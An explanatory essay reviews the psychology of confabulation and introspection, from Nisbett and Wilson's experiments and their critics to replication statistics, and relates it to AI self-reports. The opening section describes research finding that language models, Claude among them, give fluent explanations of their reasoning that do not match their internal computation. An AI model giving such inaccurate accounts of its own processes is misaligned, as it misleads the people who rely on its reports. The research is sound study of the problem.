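# Replication of the classic confabulation and introspection experiments, and what they show about AI self-reports

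## What the experiments claimed and how a replication tests them

In psychology, confabulation means giving a false account of one's own reasons or actions without intending to deceive. Clinicians know it as a symptom of memory disorders. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. Asked how he had four children, he said they were adopted. They were not, but Henry believed what he said. Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued that healthy people do something similar when they explain ordinary choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known argument for this in 1977.

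Writers disagree about whether a confabulated account has to be false. Bortolotti prefers to call it ill-grounded, because a person with no access to the relevant evidence may still give a true account by accident. The narrower sense, a false account, is more practical for experiments because an experimenter can't easily detect a lucky guess.

Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that outside observers cannot. Someone who sees their own scowl in a mirror and concludes that they are angry has learned something about their own mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out that few philosophers would count this as introspection. Anyone else in the room could have drawn the same conclusion from their face. A self-report is whatever a person or an AI system says about its own states, reasons or processes. It may rest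 on introspection, on inference from behaviour, or on very little.

Writers on AI cite this research because a language model will also give a fluent reason when asked why it did something, and that reason may not describe what produced the output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a simple example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one, but the researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the internal ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, offer Nisbett and Wilson's work as a cautionary analogy for such cases, but warn readers not to treat models as people.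 *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the same work as showing that healthy humans "routinely confabulate", and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the parallel for a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into English sentences. All of them take the human finding as established, although the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the evidence behind Nisbett and Wilson's position contentious.

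Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot separate introspection from confabulation in a model. He therefore plants a known concept in the model's internal activity and checks whether its self-report changes to match. Psychologists cannot do this to human subjects and have to rely on external evidence, so their conclusion rests on several claims that can fail separately.

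### Three claims in one study

Suppose French accordion music is playing in a supermarket, and a shopper named Clara puts a bottle of French red in her trolley. A researcher at the till asks her why she chose it, and she says, "It goes with lamb." A psychologist can call this confabulation only if three claims are true. The influence claim is that the music changed what she bought. The unawareness claim is that she did not notice the music or its effect on her. The construction claim is that she based her answer on general beliefs about how people choose wine, not on any access to how she chose this one.

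Suppose the influence claim is false. Clara always reaches for the bottle at eye level and would have bought the same one without the music. She never noticed the accordion, and her answer about the lamb is a stock one she put together at the till. The reason she gave is still false, but the researcher has misidentified the true one. If the researcher asks whether the music affected her and she says no, she is right.

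Now suppose that the music did sway Clara and that she noticed. It made her think of France, and she went along with the idea. But a stranger is asking, and "I liked the tune" sounds silly, so she gives the stock answer about lamb. Here the unawareness claim fails, while the other two hold. Clara is being evasive, and on Bortolotti's account this is a form of lying rather than confabulation, because she knows that what she reports is untrue.

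The construction claim can also be false on its own. Suppose Clara doesn't notice the music, but it reminds her of a dinner in Lyon where she drank red wine with lamb. She decides to cook that meal and buys the wine for it. Her answer is then an accurate report of what she had in mind when she chose, although she doesn't know that the music brought it to mind.

Clara has real counterparts in a supermarket experiment by psychologists at the University of Leicester, which Browne (1997) described in *Chardonnay Chauvinism*. The psychologists displayed four French and four German wines, each under its national flag, and swapped the positions halfway through a two-week test. They alternated French and German music. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds*, customers bought 40 French and 8 German bottles on the French-music days; on the German-music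 days, they bought 12 French and 22 German. Only 6 of 44 customers said that the music had influenced them. In a fuller report, *The Influence of In-Store Music on Wine Selections*, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) took the questionnaire answers as a sign that customers were unaware of the effect.

Then *In-store selection of wine* (2003) reported a field replication with 435 visitors to a wine store, in which the music made no significant difference. One null result in a different kind of shop does not prove that the original effect was a fluke. But if it was, the 38 customers who did not credit the music were not overlooking an influence on their choice.

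Even taken at face value, the original counts show only that music influenced shoppers as a group, not that any particular shopper who denied its influence was confabulating. French wine made up 83% of sales under French music and 35% under German music. If each bottle represents one shopper, and the music never pushed anyone away from the wine it suggested, then about 35 of every 83 people who bought French wine under French music would also have bought it under German music. Those 35 could truthfully say that it made no difference which of the two they heard, but the data don't identify them.

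### Close and conceptual replications

A close replication keeps as near as possible to the original materials and procedure. For the supermarket study, a researcher would find a similar shop, put out the same wines under the same flags, play the same tapes and ask the same question at the till. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a deliberately different procedure, such as playing the music in a restaurant and counting what people order. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, a review of attempts to repeat experiments on incidental cues, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) explain that close replications bear on the credibility of a single finding, while conceptual ones show whether the idea carries over to other settings. If the restaurant study finds no effect, a defender of the supermarket result can blame the change of setting, but that defence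 is harder to make when a close replication fails.

Some psychologists still argue that such effects depend on details of context that nobody has catalogued, so a failed replication is weak evidence against the original result. Mac Giolla and colleagues side with the psychologist Daniel Simons, who replied that if only the original team can produce an effect, under conditions it cannot specify, the finding adds little to our knowledge. Simons's argument seems stronger, though it shifts the burden of proof and doesn't show that the original result was false.

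In a registered replication report, many laboratories repeat a study using one protocol, which reviewers examine and finalize before anyone collects data. This format somewhat weakens the appeal to context. If an unknown feature of the setting matters, results from twenty laboratories should vary more than they would by chance. If they all cluster near zero, there is little variation for context to explain.

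Preregistration is a simpler safeguard that a single laboratory can use. The researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data. Without this record, a team that measured five outcomes can report only the one that supported its hypothesis, or look at the results and then drop participants whose data did not fit. Mac Giolla and colleagues explain that researchers are strongly tempted to do this because careers depend on publication and journals favour positive results.

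### How a small effect becomes a large published one

Researchers usually report a difference between groups as an effect size. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If shoppers rate their appetite for French wine on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, and French music raises the average from 5.0 to 5.4, then d is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2, a small effect.

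By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Publication bias is the tendency for significant results to be published while others are not. Low power and publication bias do more harm together than either does alone.

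Suppose the true effect of the music is d = 0.2, and 100 laboratories each test it on 20 people with French music and 20 without. With groups that small, the standard error of the measured d is roughly the square root of 2/20, or 0.32. A study needs a measured d of about twice that, 0.64, to reach significance, so a laboratory that measures the true value will get a nonsignificant result. About nine of the hundred will, by chance, get a significant result in the predicted direction, and their average d will be about 0.8. If journals publish only those nine, readers will see no failures and an average effect four times the true one.

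| People per group | True d | Significant in the predicted direction | Average d among those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | about 9 in 100 | about 0.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 or 3 in 100 | about 0.8 |
| 394 | 0.2 | about 80 in 100 | a little over 0.2 |

The middle row is worrying because when the music has no effect, the few published results show almost the same average effect as when it has a small one. A reader who doesn't know how many studies went unpublished has no good way to tell the two situations apart.

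Inflated effect sizes also mislead people who plan replications. A researcher who trusts the published effect of 0.8 will calculate that 26 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting it. But the true effect is 0.2, and a study of that size has only about a 10% chance of detecting it. The replication will probably fail, and the failure will look like evidence against an effect that is small but real. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 394 people per group.

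Suppose someone runs that larger study and measures an effect of 0.2. The result is significant and in the original direction, but it does not match the original size. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, far below the published 0.8. Mac Giolla and colleagues therefore look at significance, direction and size separately. Saying only that a finding "replicated" leaves out which of these criteria it met. Replications commonly find smaller effects than the original studies did. According to FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a crowd-sourced catalogue of repeated studies in the social sciences, even the effects that do replicate are only about half their first reported size. The catalogue's compilers warn that they have not consistently validated its entries, so it is more useful as a guide to the literature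 than as a source of exact figures.

### The same result with a different explanation

If forty supermarkets repeated the wine study and again found that the music shifted sales and most customers denied that it affected them, the influence claim would be about as secure as claims in psychology get. The construction claim would be no more secure than after the first study, because customers would have been asked the same question in the same way, with any flaws it had.

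Bortolotti uses three imagined shoppers, adapted from one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, to show what might be wrong with a participant's explanation. Each chooses the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says it was the brightest. Sylvia believes it is the brightest and picks it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate although her belief is false. Roberto picks it because of its position and then gives brightness as a plausible reason, which is confabulation. Swati also picks by position, but she hears "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify the choice, so she gives a good reason for buying stockings without meaning to describe what made her pick it. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the actual experiment but allows that some participants may have been like Sylvia or Swati. Because all three shoppers give the same answer,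 collecting more such answers would not show which kind of shopper gave them.

An experimenter has to change the procedure to tell these cases apart. One could ask explicitly for causes, ask sooner, or let people answer in private. Another method is an observer comparison, which tests whether people explain their own choices better than outsiders who have the same information. If outsiders do just as well, the choosers may be guessing too. But a reason can be easy to guess and still be true, as when someone buys red wine to go with lamb.

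### Two views of the human evidence

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have no special access to the causes of their choices and explain their own behavior much as they would explain a stranger's, from general beliefs about what makes people act. Their claim is narrower than many citations suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they thought people could know their own attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty", and denied access only to the processes behind them.

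The rival view is that people often know why they chose as they did, and that the experiments have not shown otherwise. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that participants often correctly name the considerations they acted on but are largely unaware of why they take those considerations to be reasons. On this account, Clara did buy the wine for the lamb, and the accordion is part of a separate explanation of how lamb came to mind.

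The two sides disagree about whether the hidden influences in the classic experiments were real, and about whether the participants were unaware of them or only questioned badly. When outside observers give the same reasons as the people who chose, one side infers that both groups are guessing, and the other infers that ordinary reasons are easy to guess. These empirical disputes reflect a more basic disagreement about whether someone who asks "why did you choose that?" is asking for the consideration the person acted on or for everything that caused the choice.

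## The case that people make up the reasons they give

By the mid-1970s several psychologists had written that people cannot observe their own thinking, but they relied on research into perception and memory and cited no data on choice, judgement or problem solving. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered such data in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They also wanted to explain why people still give reasons for what they do, which the earlier writers had left out. Someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it, but will readily explain why they took a job or why they dislike a neighbour. If people cannot observe the process in either case, their explanations about the job or the neighbour must come from another source.

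Nisbett and Wilson reached three conclusions. The first is that people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice. They may not know that the stimulus was there, may not know that their response changed, or may know both but not realise that the stimulus affected the response.

The second conclusion, the construction claim, is that people may explain their responses by judging whether the stimulus is the kind of thing that would produce such a response, without consulting any memory of the process. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a man who enjoyed a party says he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checking only that his worst enemies were not there.

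Third, the reports are sometimes correct, because the general theory happens to fit the case. People who cite the paper often forget this conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up to someone, hits him and leaves, the victim will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. They also allowed that people sometimes do better than onlookers because they know more of the relevant facts, such as their past reactions, what they were attending to and what they intended. To refute Nisbett and Wilson, a critic therefore has to show that people do better than an outsider who has the same facts and reasons from general theories, not just that people are often right about themselves.

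Part of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from experiments on cognitive dissonance and misattribution, in which participants rarely mentioned the manipulation that had changed their behaviour. Those experiments often used deception, which might mislead people in ways that ordinary life does not, so Nisbett and Wilson also ran small studies of more everyday judgements. They admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This attempt to bias the studies mostly failed, because they were no better than their participants at guessing which stimuli would matter. Most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of those they had ruled out did.

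### The stockings

In the most famous of these studies, presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson tried to sway opinions of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. The smell didn't work, but the position of the clothes made a difference. In one version, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and then explained their choice.

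*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, quotes Wilson and Nisbett's 1978 breakdown of choices by position. From left to right, the four pairs of stockings were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the 52 people. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected them, usually with a worried glance suggesting they thought they had misheard the question or were dealing with a madman.

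The sample is small, but a split this uneven would occur by chance only 1 to 2% of the time. An even split would have given each pair 13 choices, so the result could have arisen even if position swayed only about 11 of the 52 people. The other 41 could not have been responding to a real difference in quality, because the pairs did not differ in quality.

Later attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. In a series of experiments reported in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found a preference for the rightmost object in only one spatial arrangement. According to Nakajima and colleagues, Arie Kruglanski's group found the effect with athletic socks in 2005, but only when passers-by were under time pressure.

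Nakajima and colleagues did find a preference for the right in Japan. Diners at a campus cafeteria took an average of about 66 pairs of chopsticks from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. The preference was weaker in three supermarkets. Where a product filled two rows, shoppers took 738 items from the right row and 620 from the left. But Nakajima and colleagues had modelled the supermarket study on one by Nicholas Christenfeld in California, where shoppers preferred the middle rows.

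Studies of position effects usually find that people prefer the middle option. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan (2011) knew of only three exceptions in which the first or last position had the advantage, and the stockings were one of them. *Location, Location, Location* (Bar-Hillel, 2011) also found that a middle preference was the most common result, though the effects were inconsistent. People preferred the middle even for socks in *Preferring the One in the Middle* (Rodway, Schepman and Lambert, 2012), where five identical pairs were arranged vertically. In *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012), people shown two consumer items in quick succession were more likely to choose the first.

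The influence claim therefore holds in a weak form. Position often affects which object people pick, but the favoured position changes with the setting, and the strong preference for objects on the right in the original study may not be typical.

The reason for the pull is also uncertain. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen everything. Nakajima and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that people take what is nearest the hand they are using. In an earlier mock-shop experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, under a pretext, to influence which hand they used. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63% from the leftmost. If something similar happened with the stockings, Nisbett and Wilson were wrong about the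 mechanism. But the shoppers' explanations would be no more accurate, because a shopper who credited the weave would have missed the influence of her hand instead of the influence of position.

The unawareness claim has been tested less. Nakajima and colleagues counted chopsticks and packets in their two field studies and did not ask anyone for reasons. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a test of introspection should not ask about the causes of a decision. Kuehberger and colleagues found that people could correctly predict the position bias if they had enough help imagining the situation, so people can evidently think of position as a cause. But predicting what people will pick is easier than admitting to a stranger that position influenced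 your own choice of stockings.

### Word pairs, a lecturer and two cords

In another study, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer in a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

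As with the wine shoppers, some of those answers may have been true, since roughly half of the students who gave a target answer after a cue would have given it anyway. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them, which is a reasonable estimate on average. But they credited the wrong pairs. For each cue, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number it had really influenced. For example, if 8 of 40 students who saw a cue said "Tide", compared with 4 of 40 who didn't see it, the cue probably swayed about 4 students. If 6 credited it, the ratio would be 150%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the true effects. The students seem to have been guessing based on which pairs sounded influential.

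The word-pair experiment is better evidence of unawareness than the stocking experiment, because crediting a word pair was not very embarrassing and a third of the students were willing to do it. The claim that the word pairs influenced answers also looks solid within the study, since all eight cues shifted answers in the predicted direction.

The lecturer study tested the halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression of someone to affect judgements of their particular traits. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and enthusiastically, and half saw him play a rigid autocrat who distrusted his students. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

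The experimenters then asked some students whether how much they liked the teacher had affected these ratings, and asked others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Students in both conditions strongly denied that their liking had any effect. Those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which reverses the actual cause and effect. The evidence is weakest for mannerisms, because a man acting coldly may well gesture differently. His appearance and accent were essentially the same in both versions.

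In 1981, Wilson, Gordon Wetzel and James Kort found that this effect persisted even when they warned people about it. This supports the original finding but is not an independent check, since Wilson worked on both studies.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of objects and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as adding an extension cord, but after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the answer within 45 seconds.

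When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier kept asking, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even those reports are doubtful, because Maier had also found that people credited a hint that didn't help. This hint, twirling a weight on a cord, had not helped anyone solve the problem. Some people saw it before the useful hint, and all of them said it had helped and denied that the useful one had played any part.

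The decoy separates noticing a cause from recognizing its influence. These people remembered a hint and were willing to credit one, so embarrassment cannot explain their mistake. However, the experiment used a single spatial puzzle, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that spatial reasoning may be unusually hard to put into words. In a 2009 conceptual replication, Laura Thomas and Alejandro Lleras had people take exercise breaks while working on the two-cord problem. Those who swung their arms during the breaks were more likely to solve it than those who stretched, and most participants did not notice the connection. This supports the influence and unawareness claims using a different method, but it does not repeat the decoy test.

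The remaining studies tested for the opposite error, crediting a cause that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, 90 students watched a film either normally, out of focus or with a power saw running in the hall. Neither distraction lowered their ratings, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Wilson and Nisbett reported both errors in the four experiments of their 1978 paper, where people dismissed stimuli that had substantial effects and credited others that had little or none.

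These results need more caution than the others because they rest on the experimenters' failure to detect an effect. If the film study had 30 people in each group, it would have missed a real effect of d = 0.5 about half the time. Nisbett and Wilson themselves also raised the possibility that the students may have felt that an experimenter who apologized for the noise expected them to say it had mattered.

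### Comparing people with outsiders

The evidence so far shows at most that people give wrong reasons, not where they get them. The claim that people make up their reasons depends mainly on comparing their answers with those of outside observers, and Nisbett and Wilson built their argument around this comparison. If people explain their own behavior using shared theories, observers should give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

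An early sign came from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Participants persistently denied this influence, no matter how the experimenters phrased the question. People who only heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would not affect whether they or anyone else helped.

In a fuller test, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then asked women to read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Five details varied from one reader to another: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible they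 thought she was. They then said how each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders, who had not seen the file, read a one-line description of each detail and answered similar questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

Because the details varied independently, Nisbett and Bellows could calculate the true average effect of each one by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen it with those of readers who had not. They then calculated the correlations between the true effects, the readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers follow the same pattern exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

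| Judgement | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For intelligence, the readers were very accurate, as Nisbett and Wilson had predicted, because people broadly agree about what counts as a sign of intelligence. The outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. We cannot tell from this result alone whether the readers were introspecting, because a true reason can be easy to guess.

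The other three judgements are more informative because the readers' reports had little or no relation to the true effects but still closely resembled the outsiders' guesses. Matching wrong answers suggest a common source much more strongly than matching right answers do. The obvious source here is a shared theory about what makes people likeable or sympathetic.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. They applied it to the main evidence that seemed to favour self-knowledge, studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave each piece of information. These people had learned rules about what to weigh, and might simply have been reciting them. An experimenter could check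 by asking a stockbroker what weights another broker uses, and seeing whether those answers predict the first broker's decisions as well as his reports about himself do.

But the 1977 correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only five points, one for each detail. If the five are a sample of all the details that might have mattered, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The correlations also compare averages across readers. No one read the file both with and without the spilled coffee, so the experimenters could not tell how the coffee affected any one reader's opinion, and a reader who correctly reported an unusual reaction would not be counted as accurate. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that participants did have access to their own mental processes.

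Wilson and two colleagues tried the observer comparison with a different method in 1982. Students kept daily records of their mood and of things that might affect it, such as sleep and the weather, and later said which of these had mattered. Their reports were somewhat accurate, but strangers' guesses about what affects people's moods were about as accurate. This conceptual replication used many observations of each person, which answers part of the complaint about averages. It does not show that a close replication would reproduce every detail of the Nisbett and Bellows result.

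### Split-brain patients

In the stocking study, nobody can say which shoppers the stockings' position influenced. In some clinical cases, the experimenter knows more about what caused a person's behaviour. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech.

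In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a teenage patient, P.S., who had undergone this operation. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he saw. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had apparently not seen the snow, and it explained the shovel by relating it to the chicken's claw it had seen. Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such explanations the "interpreter" and argued that everyone has one.

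The well-known examples come from a handful of patients, including P.S. and J.W., all of whom had serious epilepsy. Researchers also disagree about what the operation divides. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in the visual field, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves a single conscious person. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the halves of the brain can still exchange some information through other pathways, or by one half detecting movements that the other has started, so good performance does not prove that consciousness is undivided.

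P.S.'s explanation remains a striking case of confabulation on either view, provided that the snow scene was unavailable to him when he spoke. It shows that a person can explain an action fluently and sincerely without the information needed to explain it correctly. But P.S. lacked that information because surgery had cut it off. The split-brain cases offer only an analogy to people with intact brains, who may or may not lack such information when they explain ordinary choices.

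### Who holds the view now

Nisbett restated the view with little qualification in a short 2006 essay that reused the original title. He wrote that people are very unreliable informants about their own behaviour and judgements, and called this the most important thing social psychologists had discovered in 50 years.

Wilson has kept the main idea but narrowed it. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of responses that come from conscious thought, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about those cases. On this view, someone who deliberately compares two flats and picks the cheaper one may know why, while someone who simply warms to one has to infer the reason. Wilson and Dunn (2004) still held in *Self-Knowledge* that people lack full access to their mental processes, even when they have no motive to hide anything from themselves.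 Christopher Berger and colleagues revisited the original paper in 2016 under the subtitle *The Little That We Can Know and Can Tell*.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that people learn about most of their own beliefs and decisions by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to understand others. The evidence they interpret includes their behaviour and circumstances, as well as inner speech and mental images that nobody else can observe. This extends Nisbett and Wilson's argument to attitudes, which they thought people knew more about than any observer could. The stocking experiment is not enough to support this extension, because a shopper can be wrong about why she prefers the rightmost pair and still know directly that she prefers it.

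## The case that people often know why they chose

Critics began answering the 1977 paper within a year. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, complained that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position as stated, because it took wrong explanations as proof that people lack access to their mental processes and treated right ones as merely good guesses. This is a little unfair, because Nisbett and Wilson did say it would count against them if people could explain their own choices better than an outsider could. But Smith and Miller also pointed out that the paper never defines the processes people supposedly can't report, which is harder to answer.

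An acquaintance told Nisbett and Wilson that he had recalled his mother's maiden name by thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They objected that this was an intermediate result and didn't explain how he had thought of the uncle. They treated the professor's report of imagining monkeys in the two-cord problem the same way. If every step a person can report counts as a "result" for that reason, then people lack access to their processes by definition, and experiments cannot test the claim.

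### Averages and individuals

Smith and Miller also objected to what the experimenters counted as a cause. In studies such as the one with the job applicant, the experimenters identified causes by comparing the average ratings of two groups. To report the effect of the spilled coffee correctly, a reader would have had to know how much she would have liked the applicant without it. She was never in that situation, so remembering how she made up her mind might not have helped her predict her reaction. The psychologist Peter White raised similar doubts in 1980 and 1988.

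Averages can also hide knowledge that individuals have. Suppose the spill changed four readers' liking for the applicant by +2, +1, 0 and −1 points, an average rise of half a point, but they report changes of +1, 0, −1 and −2, an average fall of half a point. Judging by the averages, the readers got even the direction of the effect wrong, yet their reports correlate perfectly with their true reactions. They all assume that spilling coffee makes people a point less likeable than it does, but each reader knows how her reaction differed from the others'.

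Even given this objection, the 1977 averages are evidence against complete self-knowledge. If readers had known their own reactions exactly, their average report would have matched the average effect, apart from sampling error. But the averages are compatible with a good deal of partial self-knowledge.

In 1980, White claimed to have refuted Nisbett and Wilson, proposing that people report causes more accurately when they remember more of what happened. Sprangers and colleagues (1987), in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson*, found no support for this in White's own data or in a new experiment with 51 undergraduates. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect, but White's data provided no evidence of one either. Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, credit White's 1988 review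 with documenting how inconclusive the debate had become.

### How and when to ask

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed a model of how people produce introspective reports and used it to determine when those reports are reliable (Von Eckhardt 2017, *Introspection, psychology of*). Roughly, people can report what they are attending to while they attend to it, and can often still recall it just afterwards. If an experimenter asks later, or asks about something they never attended to, they have to work out an answer. A general "why" question also leads people to work out an answer, because it invites them to explain themselves even when they could have recalled what went through their minds. Ericsson and Simon preferred to have people think aloud during a task.

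The complaint about delay only slightly weakens the 1977 paper. Nisbett and Wilson said that in almost all the research they discussed, the experimenters had asked immediately, often within seconds. They also agreed with Ericsson and Simon that delay makes explanations less reliable, since they expected them to become more stereotyped as time passed.

Older research shows why the complaint about wording is more serious. In experiments from the 1950s, participants said whatever words came to mind. When the experimenter said "uh huh" or "good" after each plural noun, they began to say more plural nouns. Early investigators reported that participants didn't know this was happening. Later investigators questioned participants at length and found that everyone who had learned the pattern was aware of it. Nisbett and Wilson mentioned the suspicion that participants had got the idea from the long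 questioning.

A 1969 study by Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer weakens that suspicion. Each participant was led to believe he was the experimenter, while his supposed subject secretly rewarded him for certain behaviour. Even under extensive questioning, participants reported no awareness of the connection. Long questioning evidently does not always plant the idea, so some of the earlier participants may really have known what was influencing them, though Rosenfeld and Baer's own participants seem not to have known.

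Ben Newell and David Shanks, two psychologists who doubt most claims about unconscious influence, turned such concerns into a general standard. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set four criteria for a fair test of awareness:

- **Reliability:** the answers should not depend on things that had no effect on the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter or avoid embarrassment.
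- **Relevance:** the questions should ask only about information that the behaviour depended on.
- **Immediacy:** the experimenter should ask during the behaviour, if asking doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** people should have the best possible conditions for remembering, such as the same cues in front of them as when they chose.

Relevance is the criterion experimenters most easily overlook. In Newell and Shanks's example, a diner orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, but has forgotten that her mother once told her it was a good source of iron. Like Clara with her memory of Lyon, she can correctly report the immediate cause of her choice without knowing the remote one. Newell and Shanks think it would be wrong to call such a decision unconscious.

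### The stockings again

Newell and Shanks apply the same reasoning to the stockings experiment, following an argument that Smith and Miller made in 1978. Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that shoppers usually examined the four pairs from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before it and switches her preference to the new pair if it is no worse. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up choosing the rightmost. Position affected only the order in which she looked, so she would be right to say that she chose by quality and that position did not influence her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats on four successive days and picks the one she saw on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

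This explanation is possible, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs this way. It also predicts a stronger effect than the one Wilson and Nisbett found. Anyone who worked from left to right and followed the rule strictly would have chosen the last pair, but only 40% of the shoppers did. Shoppers also mentioned particular features, such as the knit, weave or sheerness. A shopper who said the last pair was sheerer may have been right that she was judging sheerness, but she was wrong that the pairs differed.

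In a commentary published alongside Newell and Shanks, the philosopher Louise Antony raised another difficulty by asking why, if shoppers were following this rule, none of them reported it. She answers that the experiment strongly encouraged them to confabulate. They had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave had to be wrong. She compares this to testing colour vision in near darkness and concluding that people can't see colours. Introspection may work well when people have reasons, and they may fall back on general theories only when they look for a reason and find none.

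Antony's argument limits how far the stocking result generalises, but it leaves the awkward fact that the shoppers did not say they had no reason. If people can't tell when introspection has failed to reveal a reason, a confident explanation is weak evidence that they had one. In another commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) argued that Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence for unconscious influences. They also thought the mind's design makes it likely that what people do will sometimes differ from what they can report about it.

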